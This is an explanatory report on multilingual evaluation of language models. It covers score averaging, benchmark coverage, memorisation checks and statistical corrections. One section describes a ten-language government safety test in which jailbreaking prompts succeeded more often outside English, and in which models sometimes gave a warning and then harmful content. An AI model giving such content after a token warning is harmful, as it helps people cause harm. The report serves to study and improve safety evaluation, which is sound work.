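Including English usually raises the average. If English scores E, the other languages average m, and the test has n languages in total, adding English raises the average by (E − m)/n. For Sonnet 4.6, the increase is about 0.1 points on Global-MMLU and 0.2 on MILU. The increase is much larger when a test has few languages and English scores far above the others. If a model scores 95% in English and averages 50% in two other languages, adding English raises the average from 50% to 65%.

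Averages within resource tiers are more informative than one overall average, but they can still hide a failure. Anthropic gives only the averages for its 15 high-resource and 14 mid-resource languages. Sonnet 4.6 averages 2.7 points below English in the mid-resource tier, but one of those languages could be 15 points below if the other 13 averaged about 1.8 points below. Only the worst gap in the table, 16.2 points, limits how far below English any one language could be.

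Tier averages are especially hard to interpret when they are close to the score expected from guessing. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports average accuracies from 65.3% in the lowest tier to 97.9% in the highest, on a test where guessing gives 50%. Models could average 65.3% by having some ability in every language of the lowest tier, or by guessing in half of the languages and scoring about 81% in the rest. The results for individual languages in the paper's appendix would show which is true.

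The size of a gap also depends on how researchers group the languages. In Global PIQA, the open model Gemma 4 31B averaged 91.0% in high-resource languages and 75.0% in low-resource ones, a difference of 16 points. Grouping the same results by region gives averages of 88.1% for European languages and 60.5% for Sub-Saharan African ones, a difference of almost 28 points. The best models scored 100% in Norwegian and 33% in Ekpeye, but both languages are in the low-resource group, so the group's average describes neither well.

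Different papers also put the same language in different tiers. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models translate Chinese text in images into seven languages in *Rethinking Multilingual Vision-Language Translation*. They warn that strong results in high-resource languages can hide weak ones elsewhere. Their high-resource tier contains only English, and their low-resource tier contains Arabic, Russian and Hindi, whereas Anthropic counts Arabic and Russian as high-resource and Hindi as mid-resource. Two of the 11 models they tested, both from DeepSeek, scored higher in the low-resource tier than in the middle one.

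Leaving out unreadable replies can also raise scores. Anthropic calculated its Global-MMLU and MILU scores after excluding the small fraction of replies that its program couldn't read. An unreadable reply is no more useful to a customer than a wrong one. If unreadable replies were counted as wrong, a published score s would become s × (1 − u), where u is the share of replies that are unreadable. Sonnet 4.6's 76.7% in Igbo would fall to 75.9% if 1% of the replies were unreadable, and to 72.9% if 5% were.

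A small overall share of missing replies can also hide a large share in one language. If 0.5% of replies were missing across 42 languages with equally large tests, and all the missing replies were in one language, that language would be missing 21% of its replies. This is an extreme case, but such failures do tend to cluster in certain languages. In Global PIQA, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models exceeded their length limit in about 1–3% of replies, mainly in lower-resource languages. Global PIQA reran those questions with less reasoning instead of dropping them.

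### When the average is good enough

An average is easy to calculate and understand. It also gives every language the same weight, so a language with many test questions doesn't count more than one with few. *CommonLID* uses it for this reason.

The average is also much more stable than a score in one language. With 103 questions and a true score of 90%, chance can easily move a single score by 6 points in either direction. Over 131 languages, most of these random errors cancel out. The lowest score is far less stable. If a model's true score were 90% in all 131 languages, its lowest measured score would probably be about 82%, purely by chance. Someone who looked only at the lowest score could spend months trying to improve a language in which the model does no worse than in the others.

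An average over languages works well for comparing two models when the difference between them is about the same in every language. On MILU, the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 was nearly the same across the 11 languages. Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.0 points higher on average, with gains ranging from 1.4 points in Punjabi to 2.8 in Marathi. On Global-MMLU, the same two models differed by 0.8 points on average, but the changes ranged from −1.2 points in Igbo to +7.1 in Yoruba, so the average describes the change in hardly any of the low-resource languages.

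Scores in different languages are more likely to rise or fall together when a model handles all the languages fairly well and the developer's changes affect them all. This is less likely when some languages have very little training data, or when a new method depends on something that varies between languages, such as the alphabet or the quality of a translation system. Subtracting one model's score from the other's in each language is a quick way to check.

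Even when models all do better or worse in the same languages, the test may be the cause. All the models did relatively badly in French on MGSM, for example, and Peter and colleagues traced the low scores largely to faults in the benchmark.

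## How large are the gaps now, and which languages are never tested?

On multiple-choice tests, the best models of late 2026 do almost as well in Yoruba as in English, while smaller models still do clearly worse in Yoruba. But most scores that companies publish cover the same 14 or so languages, and their safety results cover even fewer.

### Claude's scores in November 2026

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Multilingual support* lists Global-MMLU results for four current Claude models in English and 14 other languages. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score. The table below shows six of the languages and the average over all 14.

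| Model | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba | Average over 14 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 99.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 | 98.9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 98.0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 | 96.3 |

Fable 5.2, the strongest of the four, loses 1.5% of its English score in Yoruba. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, loses 13%, which is hard to see from its average of 96.3%. Relative to each model's English score, a developer who chooses Haiku to save money loses little in Spanish but a lot in Yoruba.

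These percentages are relative to English scores, which Anthropic doesn't give, so readers can't convert them to gaps in percentage points. If Haiku 5.5 scored 90% in English, its Yoruba score would be 78.3%, which is 11.7 points lower. It would then get nearly 22% of the Yoruba questions wrong, more than twice the 10% it would get wrong in English. Relative scores also start well above zero, because guessing among four options gives 25%, which is already 28% of an English score of 90%.

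Anthropic left out questions that went unanswered or that its safety filters blocked, up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score. For Fable 5.2, that is about as large as the Yoruba shortfall. Counting the missing replies as wrong would lower its Yoruba score from 98.5% of its English score to 96.8% if they were all in Yoruba, or raise it to 100.2% if they were all in English. Fable 5.2 may therefore have no gap in Yoruba on this test. Haiku 5.5 would stay between 85.5% and 88.5%, so the missing replies can't explain its gap.

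Even when a model scores nearly as well in Yoruba as in English, the score is weak evidence that it writes Yoruba well. In Skorobogat and colleagues' round-trip translations, models that performed similarly in high-resource languages differed widely in low-resource ones.

### Progress since June

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, from June 2026, listed only one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 reached 52.7% of its English score in Yoruba and 78.3% in Swahili, compared with 87.0% and 94.0% for Haiku 5.5. Its average over the same 14 languages was 90.0%, which is 6.3 points lower than Haiku 5.5's. Yoruba and Swahili account for more than half of that difference.

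Larger models improved too. In Yoruba, Sonnet went from 79.7% (version 4.5) to 93.6% (version 5.5), and Opus from 80.3% (version 4.1) to 96.3% (version 5.5).

The June and November results aren't directly comparable, because the June results come from MMLU questions professionally translated into 14 languages for OpenAI, and the November results come from Global-MMLU. Sonnet 4.5 was tested on both, which gives a rough idea of how much the change matters. On the OpenAI translations, it reached 79.7% of its English score in Yoruba and 91.1% in Swahili. On Global-MMLU, the scores Anthropic published in February work out to 78.6% and 90.5%. The change of test therefore probably explains very little of Haiku's 34-point rise.

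The settings may explain more. Haiku 5.5 ran at maximum effort, while Haiku 4.5 used an earlier reasoning mode, and Anthropic doesn't say how much reasoning that allowed. But more reasoning doesn't always go with a smaller gap. In February, Anthropic measured how many tokens (words or pieces of words) five models used to reason about 100 English Global-MMLU questions. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the smallest average gap to English, used a median of 1,078 tokens. GPT-5.2 Pro had the next smallest gap and used a median of 127, the fewest of the five.

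In June, Anthropic still described Claude's relative performance as "consistent" across widely spoken and lower-resource languages, though the table on the same page listed Haiku 4.5 at 96.4% in Spanish and 52.7% in Yoruba. The November version of the page no longer contains the sentence describing performance as consistent.

### The 27 missing languages

The November table covers 14 of the 41 languages other than English in Global-MMLU. By the tiers Anthropic used in February, these are 9 of the 15 high-resource languages, 3 of the 14 mid-resource ones and 2 of the 12 low-resource ones, Swahili and Yoruba. Anthropic said in February that the loss was concentrated in Igbo, Chichewa, Yoruba, Shona and Somali, but only Yoruba of these five is in the November table.

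Leaving them out makes the average gap look smaller. Sonnet 4.6's average gap is 4.4 points over all 41 languages. It would be about 3.1 over the 14 in the November table, if the high- and mid-resource languages among those 14 are typical of their tiers.

Yoruba scores can't substitute for scores in the missing languages. From Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the Yoruba score rose while the Igbo score fell. If Anthropic trained its newer models on a lot more Yoruba text, their Yoruba scores could rise without any change in Igbo. Anthropic wrote in February that it was working to improve Claude in low-resource languages generally. Scores for all 41 languages would show how widely that work has succeeded.

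Other organizations report results for nearly the same languages. Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* covers the same 14 languages plus English and Burmese. *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, an article in the translation-industry publication Slator, describes OpenAI's results for GPT-5 on MMLU, professionally translated into 13 languages. Companies seem to report largely on the languages OpenAI chose for its translation project, probably because its test was ready to use.

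On Artificial Analysis' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the highest average, 93.2%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 92.7%. Because the test averages 16 languages, an eight-point difference in Burmese alone could produce that lead. On Global PIQA, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro did little better than guessing in Ekpeye. The largest gaps of 2026 are in languages that these widely used language lists leave out.

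### How many languages have tests?

In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (October 2026), Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues audited 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. They had Claude Opus 4.6 extract the details from each benchmark's paper, then checked them by hand. They counted dataset-language pairs, so a dataset in ten languages counts as ten pairs, and each pair counts once even if several benchmarks include it.

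Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets, but 36% of the languages appear in only one. (The paper also puts this number at 48 languages, which would be 22%.) When a language has only one dataset, researchers can't check a surprising score against another test, so a problem like the one with French on MGSM would be much harder to notice.

The audit includes 62 languages from Sub-Saharan Africa, 45 from Europe and 43 from South Asia. It includes 14 from the Americas, 9 from Central Asia and 2 from Oceania, where people speak more than 1,400 languages. Indo-European languages make up 38% of the total. Two of the languages are Quechuan, and three belong to the family that includes Thai and Lao.

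The languages missing from all 51 benchmarks are mostly those with the least data. Joshi and colleagues' two lowest classes contain 2,413 languages. Roughly 142 of these appear in at least one benchmark, making up about 65% of the 219 languages covered. About 94% of the languages in the two classes appear in none.

This percentage is approximate because the audit covers only a selection of benchmarks. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite another survey that covers more than 2,000 benchmarks. The translation test FLORES-200 alone includes three languages of Oceania (Fijian, Māori and Samoan), while the audit counts two. Some of the missing languages must have a test somewhere, but probably not one that developers use when they release a model.

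### What the available tests cover

A language can be in a benchmark and still be tested on only a few kinds of task. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted the datasets into 15 kinds of task. The ten languages in the best-served class have tests for a median of 14 kinds, while the 160 low-resource languages typically have tests for one to three.

For languages in the lowest class, translation makes up 29% of the dataset-language pairs, and sentiment analysis and other classification tasks make up 25%. Coding, safety and instruction following account for about 1% each. A good result in one of these languages may only mean that the model can tell a positive comment from a negative one, so it is a poor reason to expect useful answers about a loan or an illness.

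In 56% of the dataset-language pairs, the questions are translated from English. In 36%, speakers wrote them in the language itself, and in the remaining 8% they are partly adapted. If each dataset is counted once, 35% are translated and 53% are original. The translated datasets must therefore cover more languages on average, which is the main attraction of translating a test.

Original questions are rarest in the lowest class, at about 20% of pairs, compared with about 40% in the highest. So for many low-resource languages, the only score comes from one translated test, and nobody can tell how much of a low score is due to the translation. The audit is little help in judging quality, because only 8 of the 51 benchmarks describe their annotators' backgrounds, such as origin or education.

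### Have the models seen the questions?

Relying on a single test is also a problem if the model saw that test during training. Uppadhyay and colleagues compared seven recent models' performance on the original questions and on nine paraphrases of each. A clear advantage on the originals suggests memorization. They found such an advantage in 67.9% of model-language pairs on PAWS-X, 45.5% on MGSM and 21.0% on AfriMGSM, an African-language version of MGSM.

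The audit flagged only 1.7% of pairs on Global-MMLU. Its threshold would flag about 5% by chance, so it found no sign that the models had memorized the test. This makes the high Global-MMLU scores of late 2026 somewhat more believable, although the audit didn't test the newest Claude models.

In a second check, the models had to pick the original question from among slightly altered copies. On MGSM, they did so in up to 44.0% of cases in English and 29.6% in other languages, compared with about 20% by guessing. This fits Peter and colleagues' warning that models may have seen the English questions, which would exaggerate the gap.

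Both checks are weaker in low-resource languages because they rely on a language model to write the paraphrases or altered copies. GPT-4.1 changed only 5.8% of the text in the Amharic questions, compared with 48.1% in the English Global-MMLU questions. A model that had seen all the Amharic questions could still appear not to know them, because the original is hard to pick out from nearly identical copies.

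### Safety results by language

The shortage is worst for safety. Uppadhyay and colleagues found only about 25 dataset-language pairs on safety, which could be as few as five tests in five languages each. The total is probably higher, because they also report that safety makes up 7% of the 360 pairs in the best-served class, or about 25 in that class alone. In the lowest class, safety makes up about 1% of 178 pairs, or roughly two.

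Developers publish little to fill this gap. The team also examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. About a third reported no multilingual tests, and only four, all from Anthropic and Cohere, reported multilingual safety results. One of the four was Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which Anthropic reported rates of harmless responses in seven languages, none of them low-resource.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) groups many of its safety results by type of harm, such as self-harm, violence and cybersecurity. Readers can use these groups to see whether a model handles one topic worse than another, but they would also need results by language to see whether it handles the same topic worse in Swahili than in English.

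*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites emerging evidence that safety training can be less effective in some languages, particularly lower-resource ones. The brief comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes leading AI developers.

### A joint test in ten languages

The most detailed comparison by language comes from a joint exercise by government institutes. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, February 2025) gives a first account, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

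The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and reported their scores anonymously as Model A and Model B. The English material had 699 prompts:

- 251 that tried to make the model disregard its instructions, which the report calls jailbreaking
- 148 about private or sensitive information
- 100 about violations of intellectual property
- 100 about violent crime
- 100 about non-violent crime

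Some of the prompts were harmless, so a model that refused everything wouldn't necessarily give useful replies. The institutes translated the material into nine languages, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Only part of the material was available in some languages.

Singapore then ran the prompts through both models. Another language model judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it refused the request. Human annotators made the same two judgments, and theirs counted when they disagreed with the judging model.

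On average, 85.1% of Model A's replies and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Every language was within about 10–15% of English. Protection was usually strongest for intellectual property and weakest for jailbreaking, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, English scored about 8% below the best other language for Model A and about 14% below for Model B. Some English replies opened with a warning and then gave the information anyway.

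### Findings for each language

An institute with speakers of the language wrote up each set of results. The table gives their main findings and the share of cases in which the automatic judge disagreed with people.

| Language | Safety compared with English | Language of the replies | Judge disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | No significant difference | Mostly English or Mandarin, or a mixture of Mandarin and Cantonese | 5% or less |
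| Farsi | 21 cases acceptable in English but not in Farsi | One model used English 35% of the time | 8.9% |
| French | About 1 point apart on average | French | 8.3% |
| Japanese | Jailbreaking succeeded more often: 63.7% against 26.3% for one model, 33% against 23% for the other | 62% of replies on one test set were in English | 18.9% |
| Korean | 98 jailbreaking prompts succeeded only in Korean, 29 only in English | Mostly fluent Korean | 6.7% |
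| Malay | Generally weaker | Some drift into Indonesian and English | 5% or less |
| Mandarin | Weaker | Occasionally English | 10.6% |
| Swahili | Less consistent, with some partial compliance before a refusal | Often a mixture of Swahili and English | 5% or less |
| Telugu | Inconsistent | One model used English over 75% of the time | 15.0% |

Two opposite results largely cancel out in the French average. Both models did 6 to 8 points better in French than in English on a set of prompts about private information, but 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking. A developer who saw only the 1-point gap would have no reason to work on jailbreaking in French.

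The Korean difference is too large to be chance. If the two languages were equally vulnerable, the 127 prompts that succeeded in only one of them would have split about evenly between them. For Japanese privacy prompts, by contrast, one model's rate was 91.7% in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one reply out of 48.

The results for Cantonese and Farsi aren't fully comparable with the others because their tests left out the jailbreaking prompts, on which models usually did worst in other languages. Cantonese might therefore look about as safe as English partly because its test was easier. The Farsi reviewer also found that acceptable replies in Farsi were often weaker than the English ones. When asked about denying girls an education, a model strongly condemned the idea in English but only mildly disagreed in Farsi.

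In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points in a single category, so the claim that "AI is less safe in Swahili" would describe one model much better than the other.

### When translation changes a safety test

Faulty translations affect safety tests as well as exams. One English prompt asked for help forging handwriting, but the Malay version used the more neutral word *menyalin* ("copy"). Because the requests differed, a safer or less safe reply in Malay would reveal little about the model's safety training.

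Even when a prompt is translated correctly, the act it describes can be legal in one place and illegal in another. The Cantonese reviewer judged the replies as they would apply to immigrants from Hong Kong living in Canada. One prompt about copyright mentioned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a reply that supplied the poem would not have infringed copyright there.

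Vij and colleagues recommend adapting names, places and cultural references instead of translating them literally. But adapted prompts, like natively written tests, are harder to compare across languages.

Sometimes a reply was acceptable in English but not in another language, or the reverse. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of these cases to real differences in the replies' content, and the rest to annotators judging similar replies differently.

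### When an unreadable reply counts as safe

In Telugu, many replies counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. Some were so hard to read that they could be mistaken for safe ones. One model, asked about a private individual, produced a confused account of a film career, partly in English. The reply disclosed no private information, but the model hadn't identified the question as a privacy risk.

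Safety scores can therefore be too high in the languages a model handles worst. They may also fall as the model improves. Suppose a weak model misunderstands 40 of 100 harmful requests, refuses 50 and complies with 10. Its replies would be 90% harmless. A better model that understands all 100, refuses 80 and complies with 20 would be only 80% harmless. Yet the weak model refuses 83% of the requests it understands (50 of 60), close to the better model's 80%. The requests that the weak model misunderstood account for about 7 of the 10 points between the two harmless rates.

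A model that answers Telugu prompts in English may be relying on safety training it received in English, so its score is weak evidence of how it would behave when answering in Telugu. The Telugu reviewer argued that the most appropriate reply would often have been to say that the model didn't understand the language, but the models very rarely said so.

### How reliable was the automatic judge?

People found 81 of one model's 400 Japanese replies unacceptable, but the judge caught only 41 of them. It rated 90% of the replies acceptable, while people rated 80% acceptable. For the other model, it caught 11 of the 30 replies that people found unacceptable. The judge never marked a reply unacceptable that people had accepted, so all its errors on this question made the models look safer.

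According to Vij and colleagues, the most common cause of disagreement was a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge often treated the warning as sufficient.

It also missed refusals. For the first Japanese model, it counted 17% of replies as refusals, while people counted 38%. In Farsi, it recognized a refusal only at the beginning of a reply, but Farsi refusals often start with an explanation because a blunt "no" can seem impolite.

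The judge's error rate varied by language, so a ranking of languages based only on its verdicts could be wrong. The human judgments also have limits, since only one person annotated the Telugu replies and the four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another. The Japanese team noted that annotators could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them agree with it more often.

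Each result also comes from a single run of two models that are now old. Current models understand low-resource languages much better, so they should produce fewer meaningless replies, but they can also give more usable help with harmful requests. New tests would be needed to show which effect is larger. Neither the joint exercise nor Anthropic's seven-language safety test included any of the five African languages in which Claude was weakest in February.

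## How should scores over many languages be combined and reported?

The right summary score depends on the decision it supports. A company choosing one model for customers worldwide may need a different number from a government that has to serve speakers of every official language. Reports should therefore give each language's score alongside any summary, so that readers can calculate the summary they need.

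### Six ways to combine one table

Suppose two models take a parallel test with 250 questions in each of six languages. The scores are invented, and the speaker numbers are rough and include second-language speakers.

| Language | Family | Speakers (millions) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European | 1,500 | 96 | 88 |
| Hindi | Indo-European | 600 | 90 | 86 |
| Spanish | Indo-European | 550 | 94 | 87 |
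| Swahili | Niger-Congo | 100 | 74 | 84 |
| Tamil | Dravidian | 90 | 76 | 85 |
| Yoruba | Niger-Congo | 50 | 70 | 68 |

Each model wins on three of these six summaries:

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Winner | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.3 | 83.0 | A | How well does the model do in a typical language on the list? |
| Minimum | 70 | 68 | A | How badly does it do in its weakest language? |
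| Worst gap | −26 | −20 | B | How much can a user lose by not writing in English? |
| Languages at 80% or above | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | B | In how many languages is it good enough to release? |
| Average weighted by speakers | 92.5 | 86.8 | A | How well does it do for a typical speaker? |
| Average balanced by family | 80.4 | 82.7 | B | How well does it do across different kinds of language? |

The family-balanced figure is the mean of three family averages, which for Model A is (93.3 + 72 + 76) / 3 = 80.4.

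Two of Model A's wins could easily be due to chance, because each is by only five correct answers. Model A leads on the plain average with 1,250 correct answers to 1,245, and on the minimum with 175 to 170 in Yoruba.

Model B has the smaller worst gap because it scores 8 points lower than Model A in English, even though it also scores slightly lower in Yoruba. A developer could improve this measure by making a model worse in English, so reports should give the English score alongside the worst gap.

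The share of languages above a threshold depends on the threshold chosen. At 70%, Model A passes in all six languages and Model B in five. At 90%, Model A passes in three and Model B in none. The developer should choose the threshold before seeing the scores, based on what the product needs.

Weighting by number of speakers gives English 52% of the total weight. If Model A's Yoruba score fell by another 10 points, its weighted average would fall by less than 0.2 points. The weights also count many people more than once, since a Yoruba speaker in Lagos may well speak English too.

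Balancing by family reduces the advantage of Indo-European languages, but the result depends on how families are defined. Pikuliak and Šimko point out that researchers could average over all Indo-European languages or over branches such as Slavic and Germanic, and that the choice is a matter of opinion. In this example, the choice changes which model wins. English, Hindi and Spanish belong to different branches of Indo-European, and Swahili and Yoruba to different branches of Niger-Congo, so grouping by branch puts each language in its own group. The result is the plain average again, and Model A wins. Balancing by family also gives Tamil three times the weight of Hindi, because Tamil is the only Dravidian language on the list. Like an overall average, a family average can hide a failure. Model B's 76 for Niger-Congo is the average of 84 in Swahili and 68 in Yoruba.

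### The values behind the average and the minimum

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, connect these summaries to theories of fairness. They imagine a researcher choosing between two models tested in 15 languages. The first model does better in ten languages, the second does better in three, and they tie in two. The choice would be easy if one model did at least as well as the other in every language, which economists call Pareto dominance. Neither model dominates here, so the researcher has to decide whose gains and losses matter most.

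Most researchers report the plain average, which Choudhury and Deshpande call utilitarian. Only the total matters, so a 10-point gain in Spanish makes up for a 10-point loss in Yoruba. Its advantage is that it counts every language equally and rises with every improvement. But it also allows developers to neglect the languages with little data that multilingual models are supposed to help.

Choudhury and Deshpande prefer the model with the highest minimum, following the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging inequalities by how the worst-off fare. They also give a reason that doesn't depend on caring about the worst-off. Suppose a developer doesn't know which languages users will speak, or how that will change. For any model, the least favorable mix of users is one in which everybody speaks its weakest language. The developer who wants the best guaranteed result should therefore choose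 the model whose weakest language is strongest:

best guarantee = the largest value, over the available models, of the lowest score over languages

This argument is weaker for a company that knows how much its customers use each language, because it can weight the scores accordingly and has no reason to plan for the least favorable mix of languages.

The minimum also ranks models in the same order however the scores are rescaled, as long as higher scores stay higher. Rescaling can reverse the order of two averages, which matters because a point of accuracy may not be worth the same at 90% as at 50%. For example, the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and then inverts the result, puts Model B ahead by 82.3 to 82.1.

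To see how much the choice matters, Choudhury and Deshpande reexamined published results from XTREME. XLM-R had the highest average on all nine tasks they looked at. On three of them, however, the highest minimum belonged to MMTE, a model built from the encoder of a multilingual translation system:

| Task | XLM-R, average | XLM-R, lowest language | MMTE, average | MMTE, lowest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
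| Labelling parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Answering questions (TyDiQA) | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| Finding names | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |

For part-of-speech tagging, the minimum is a much better guide to choosing a model than the average, since MMTE's average is 0.3 points lower but its lowest language score is 27 points higher. For named-entity recognition, the minimum is a bad guide. The model with the higher minimum is 7.1 points worse on average and 2.6 points better on its weakest language, where neither model is good enough to use.

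The minimum depends on a single score, so a faulty test in one language can decide the result. Choudhury and Deshpande recommend first examining unusually high and low scores and deciding whether the tests behind them are reliable enough to include. This is sensible, but it also gives developers an excuse to drop the language in which their model scores worst. Anyone who leaves out a language should still publish its score and explain why it was left out.

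They also suggest breaking ties between close averages by comparing the minimums, then the second-lowest scores if the minimums are equal, and so on. In the invented table, both the averages and the minimums differ by only five answers, so it is reasonable to treat both as ties. The second-lowest scores are 74 for Model A and 84 for Model B, which is a good reason to choose Model B unless most users write in English, Hindi or Spanish.

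### Weighting languages by demand

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, provide a formula that covers both equal weights and weights by speakers. The weight, or demand, of language *l* with *n* speakers is:

d(l) = n(l)^τ / sum of n^τ over all languages

The overall score is the sum of each language's weight times its utility, where utility is the model's score divided by the best possible score:

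M(τ) = sum of d(l) × u(l)

The exponent τ (tau) sets how strongly a language's number of speakers affects its weight. At τ = 0 every language has equal weight, and at τ = 1 the weight is proportional to the number of speakers. In the invented table, a point gained in English counts 30 times as much as a point in Yoruba at τ = 1, and about 5.5 times as much at τ = 0.5. Model A's lead over Model B grows from 0.3 points at τ = 0 to 3.5 at τ = 0.5 and 5.7 at τ = 1.

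The exponent also changes which languages take priority. When Blasi and colleagues weighted languages by number of speakers, the priorities were large languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which current technology already served fairly well. Intermediate exponents favored languages with many speakers and poor technology, such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. Exponents near zero favored small and often endangered languages, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

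The argument for speaker weighting is that an average should count people equally, because people use the model. But not every speaker is a user, and developers who follow the weights will keep improving the languages that already work. Values between 0 (equal weight for each language) and 1 (full speaker weighting) are a reasonable compromise, although the data don't show which one is right. Publishing the result at 0, 0.5 and 1 takes no extra testing.

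Blasi and colleagues sum scores over all of the world's roughly 6,500 languages, counting a language without results as zero. With equal weights, a perfect score on a 15-language test would give a total of about 0.2%. This keeps untested languages from being overlooked, but it assumes that models fail completely on all of them, which is surely false for some.

Even a score for a single language can hide differences among its speakers. In Blasi and colleagues' question-answering results, utility was about 10% lower for speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya.

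### Why the lowest score looks worse than it is

If a model is equally good in 42 languages, one of them will still have the lowest score. Suppose its true accuracy is 90% everywhere and each language has 250 questions. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a score, is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 250) = 0.019, or 1.9 points

On average, the lowest of 42 such scores lies about 2.2 standard errors below the true value, so the weakest language will appear to score about 86%. Its speakers seem to get a worse model, although they don't. The table shows how many points the lowest score falls below a true accuracy of 90% by chance:

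| Languages tested | 100 questions each | 250 questions each | 1,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 14 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 42 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 131 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

These figures assume that mistakes in different languages are independent. On a parallel test, the mistakes partly overlap because a hard question tends to be hard in every language, so the effect is smaller. Chance variation of this size can't explain a gap as large as Claude Sonnet 4.6's 16.2 points in Igbo, but it can explain many gaps of 3 or 4 points on small tests.

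The effect can also make useless work look successful. Suppose a developer adds training data for the lowest-scoring of the 42 languages and retests the model in that language with new questions. The score will probably rise by about 4 points even if the new data did nothing, because the first score was low partly through bad luck.

Measures of spread have the same problem. With 250 questions, the difference between the best and worst of the 42 equally good languages would be about 8 points. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, show this inflation for systems that detect harmful messages. They warn that the bootstrap, the usual way of putting an interval around the gap, is unreliable. It repeatedly draws new samples from the test results and recalculates the gap, and each new sample adds chance differences to those already in the results.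 *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) describes the same upward bias in several common measures of unequal performance. Researchers sometimes respond by dropping small groups, which the paper criticizes because it removes people who may already be marginalized.

For the variance, a measure of spread, a simple correction exists. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives it as:

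corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

Suppose the scores in 42 languages have a standard deviation of 3 points, and so a variance of 9. With a standard error of 1.9 points, chance accounts for about 3.6 of that variance. Subtracting it leaves a corrected variance of 5.4, which means a true standard deviation of about 2.3 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the corrected variance counts as zero.

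No correction of this kind tells a developer which language is really the weakest. Three other measures help with that:

- **Intervals.** A single score of 90% from 250 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points. Someone who looks through 42 languages for a bad one needs a stricter standard, because there are 42 chances of a false alarm. Dividing the permitted error rate by 42, known as the Bonferroni correction, widens the margin to about 6 points.
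- **Larger tests.** Four times as many questions halve the standard error.
- **Repeated measurement.** Researchers can use half of the questions to find the weakest language and the other half to estimate its score. The second score isn't biased by the selection.

Asking new questions is more useful than repeating the same ones. Repetition reduces the randomness in the model's replies, but not the luck in which questions are on the test. A program that treats 250 questions asked four times as 1,000 independent questions will report too small a standard error. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, avoids this by calculating clustered standard errors. It cites results from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), where the correct standard error could be more than three times the usual figure.

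### Measures of parity

Hupkes and Bogoychev report two main numbers for MultiLoKo, their test of local knowledge: the average score and a measure of parity, which is the best language's score minus the worst one's. Unlike the worst gap, parity doesn't use English as the reference. They advise reading the two numbers together. A model can have a small difference between languages because it does badly in all of them. Qwen2.5 72B Instruct had the smallest difference, 8.0 points, but averaged only 2.5%, with almost equally bad scores in every language. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best average, but its difference was more than four times as large.

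A growing difference between the best and worst languages isn't always bad, because it can come from improvement in most languages. In Sabadin and colleagues' tests, more capable systems were better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones in nine languages, but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. A developer who wanted only to keep the difference small would have had to reject the improvements in those nine languages.

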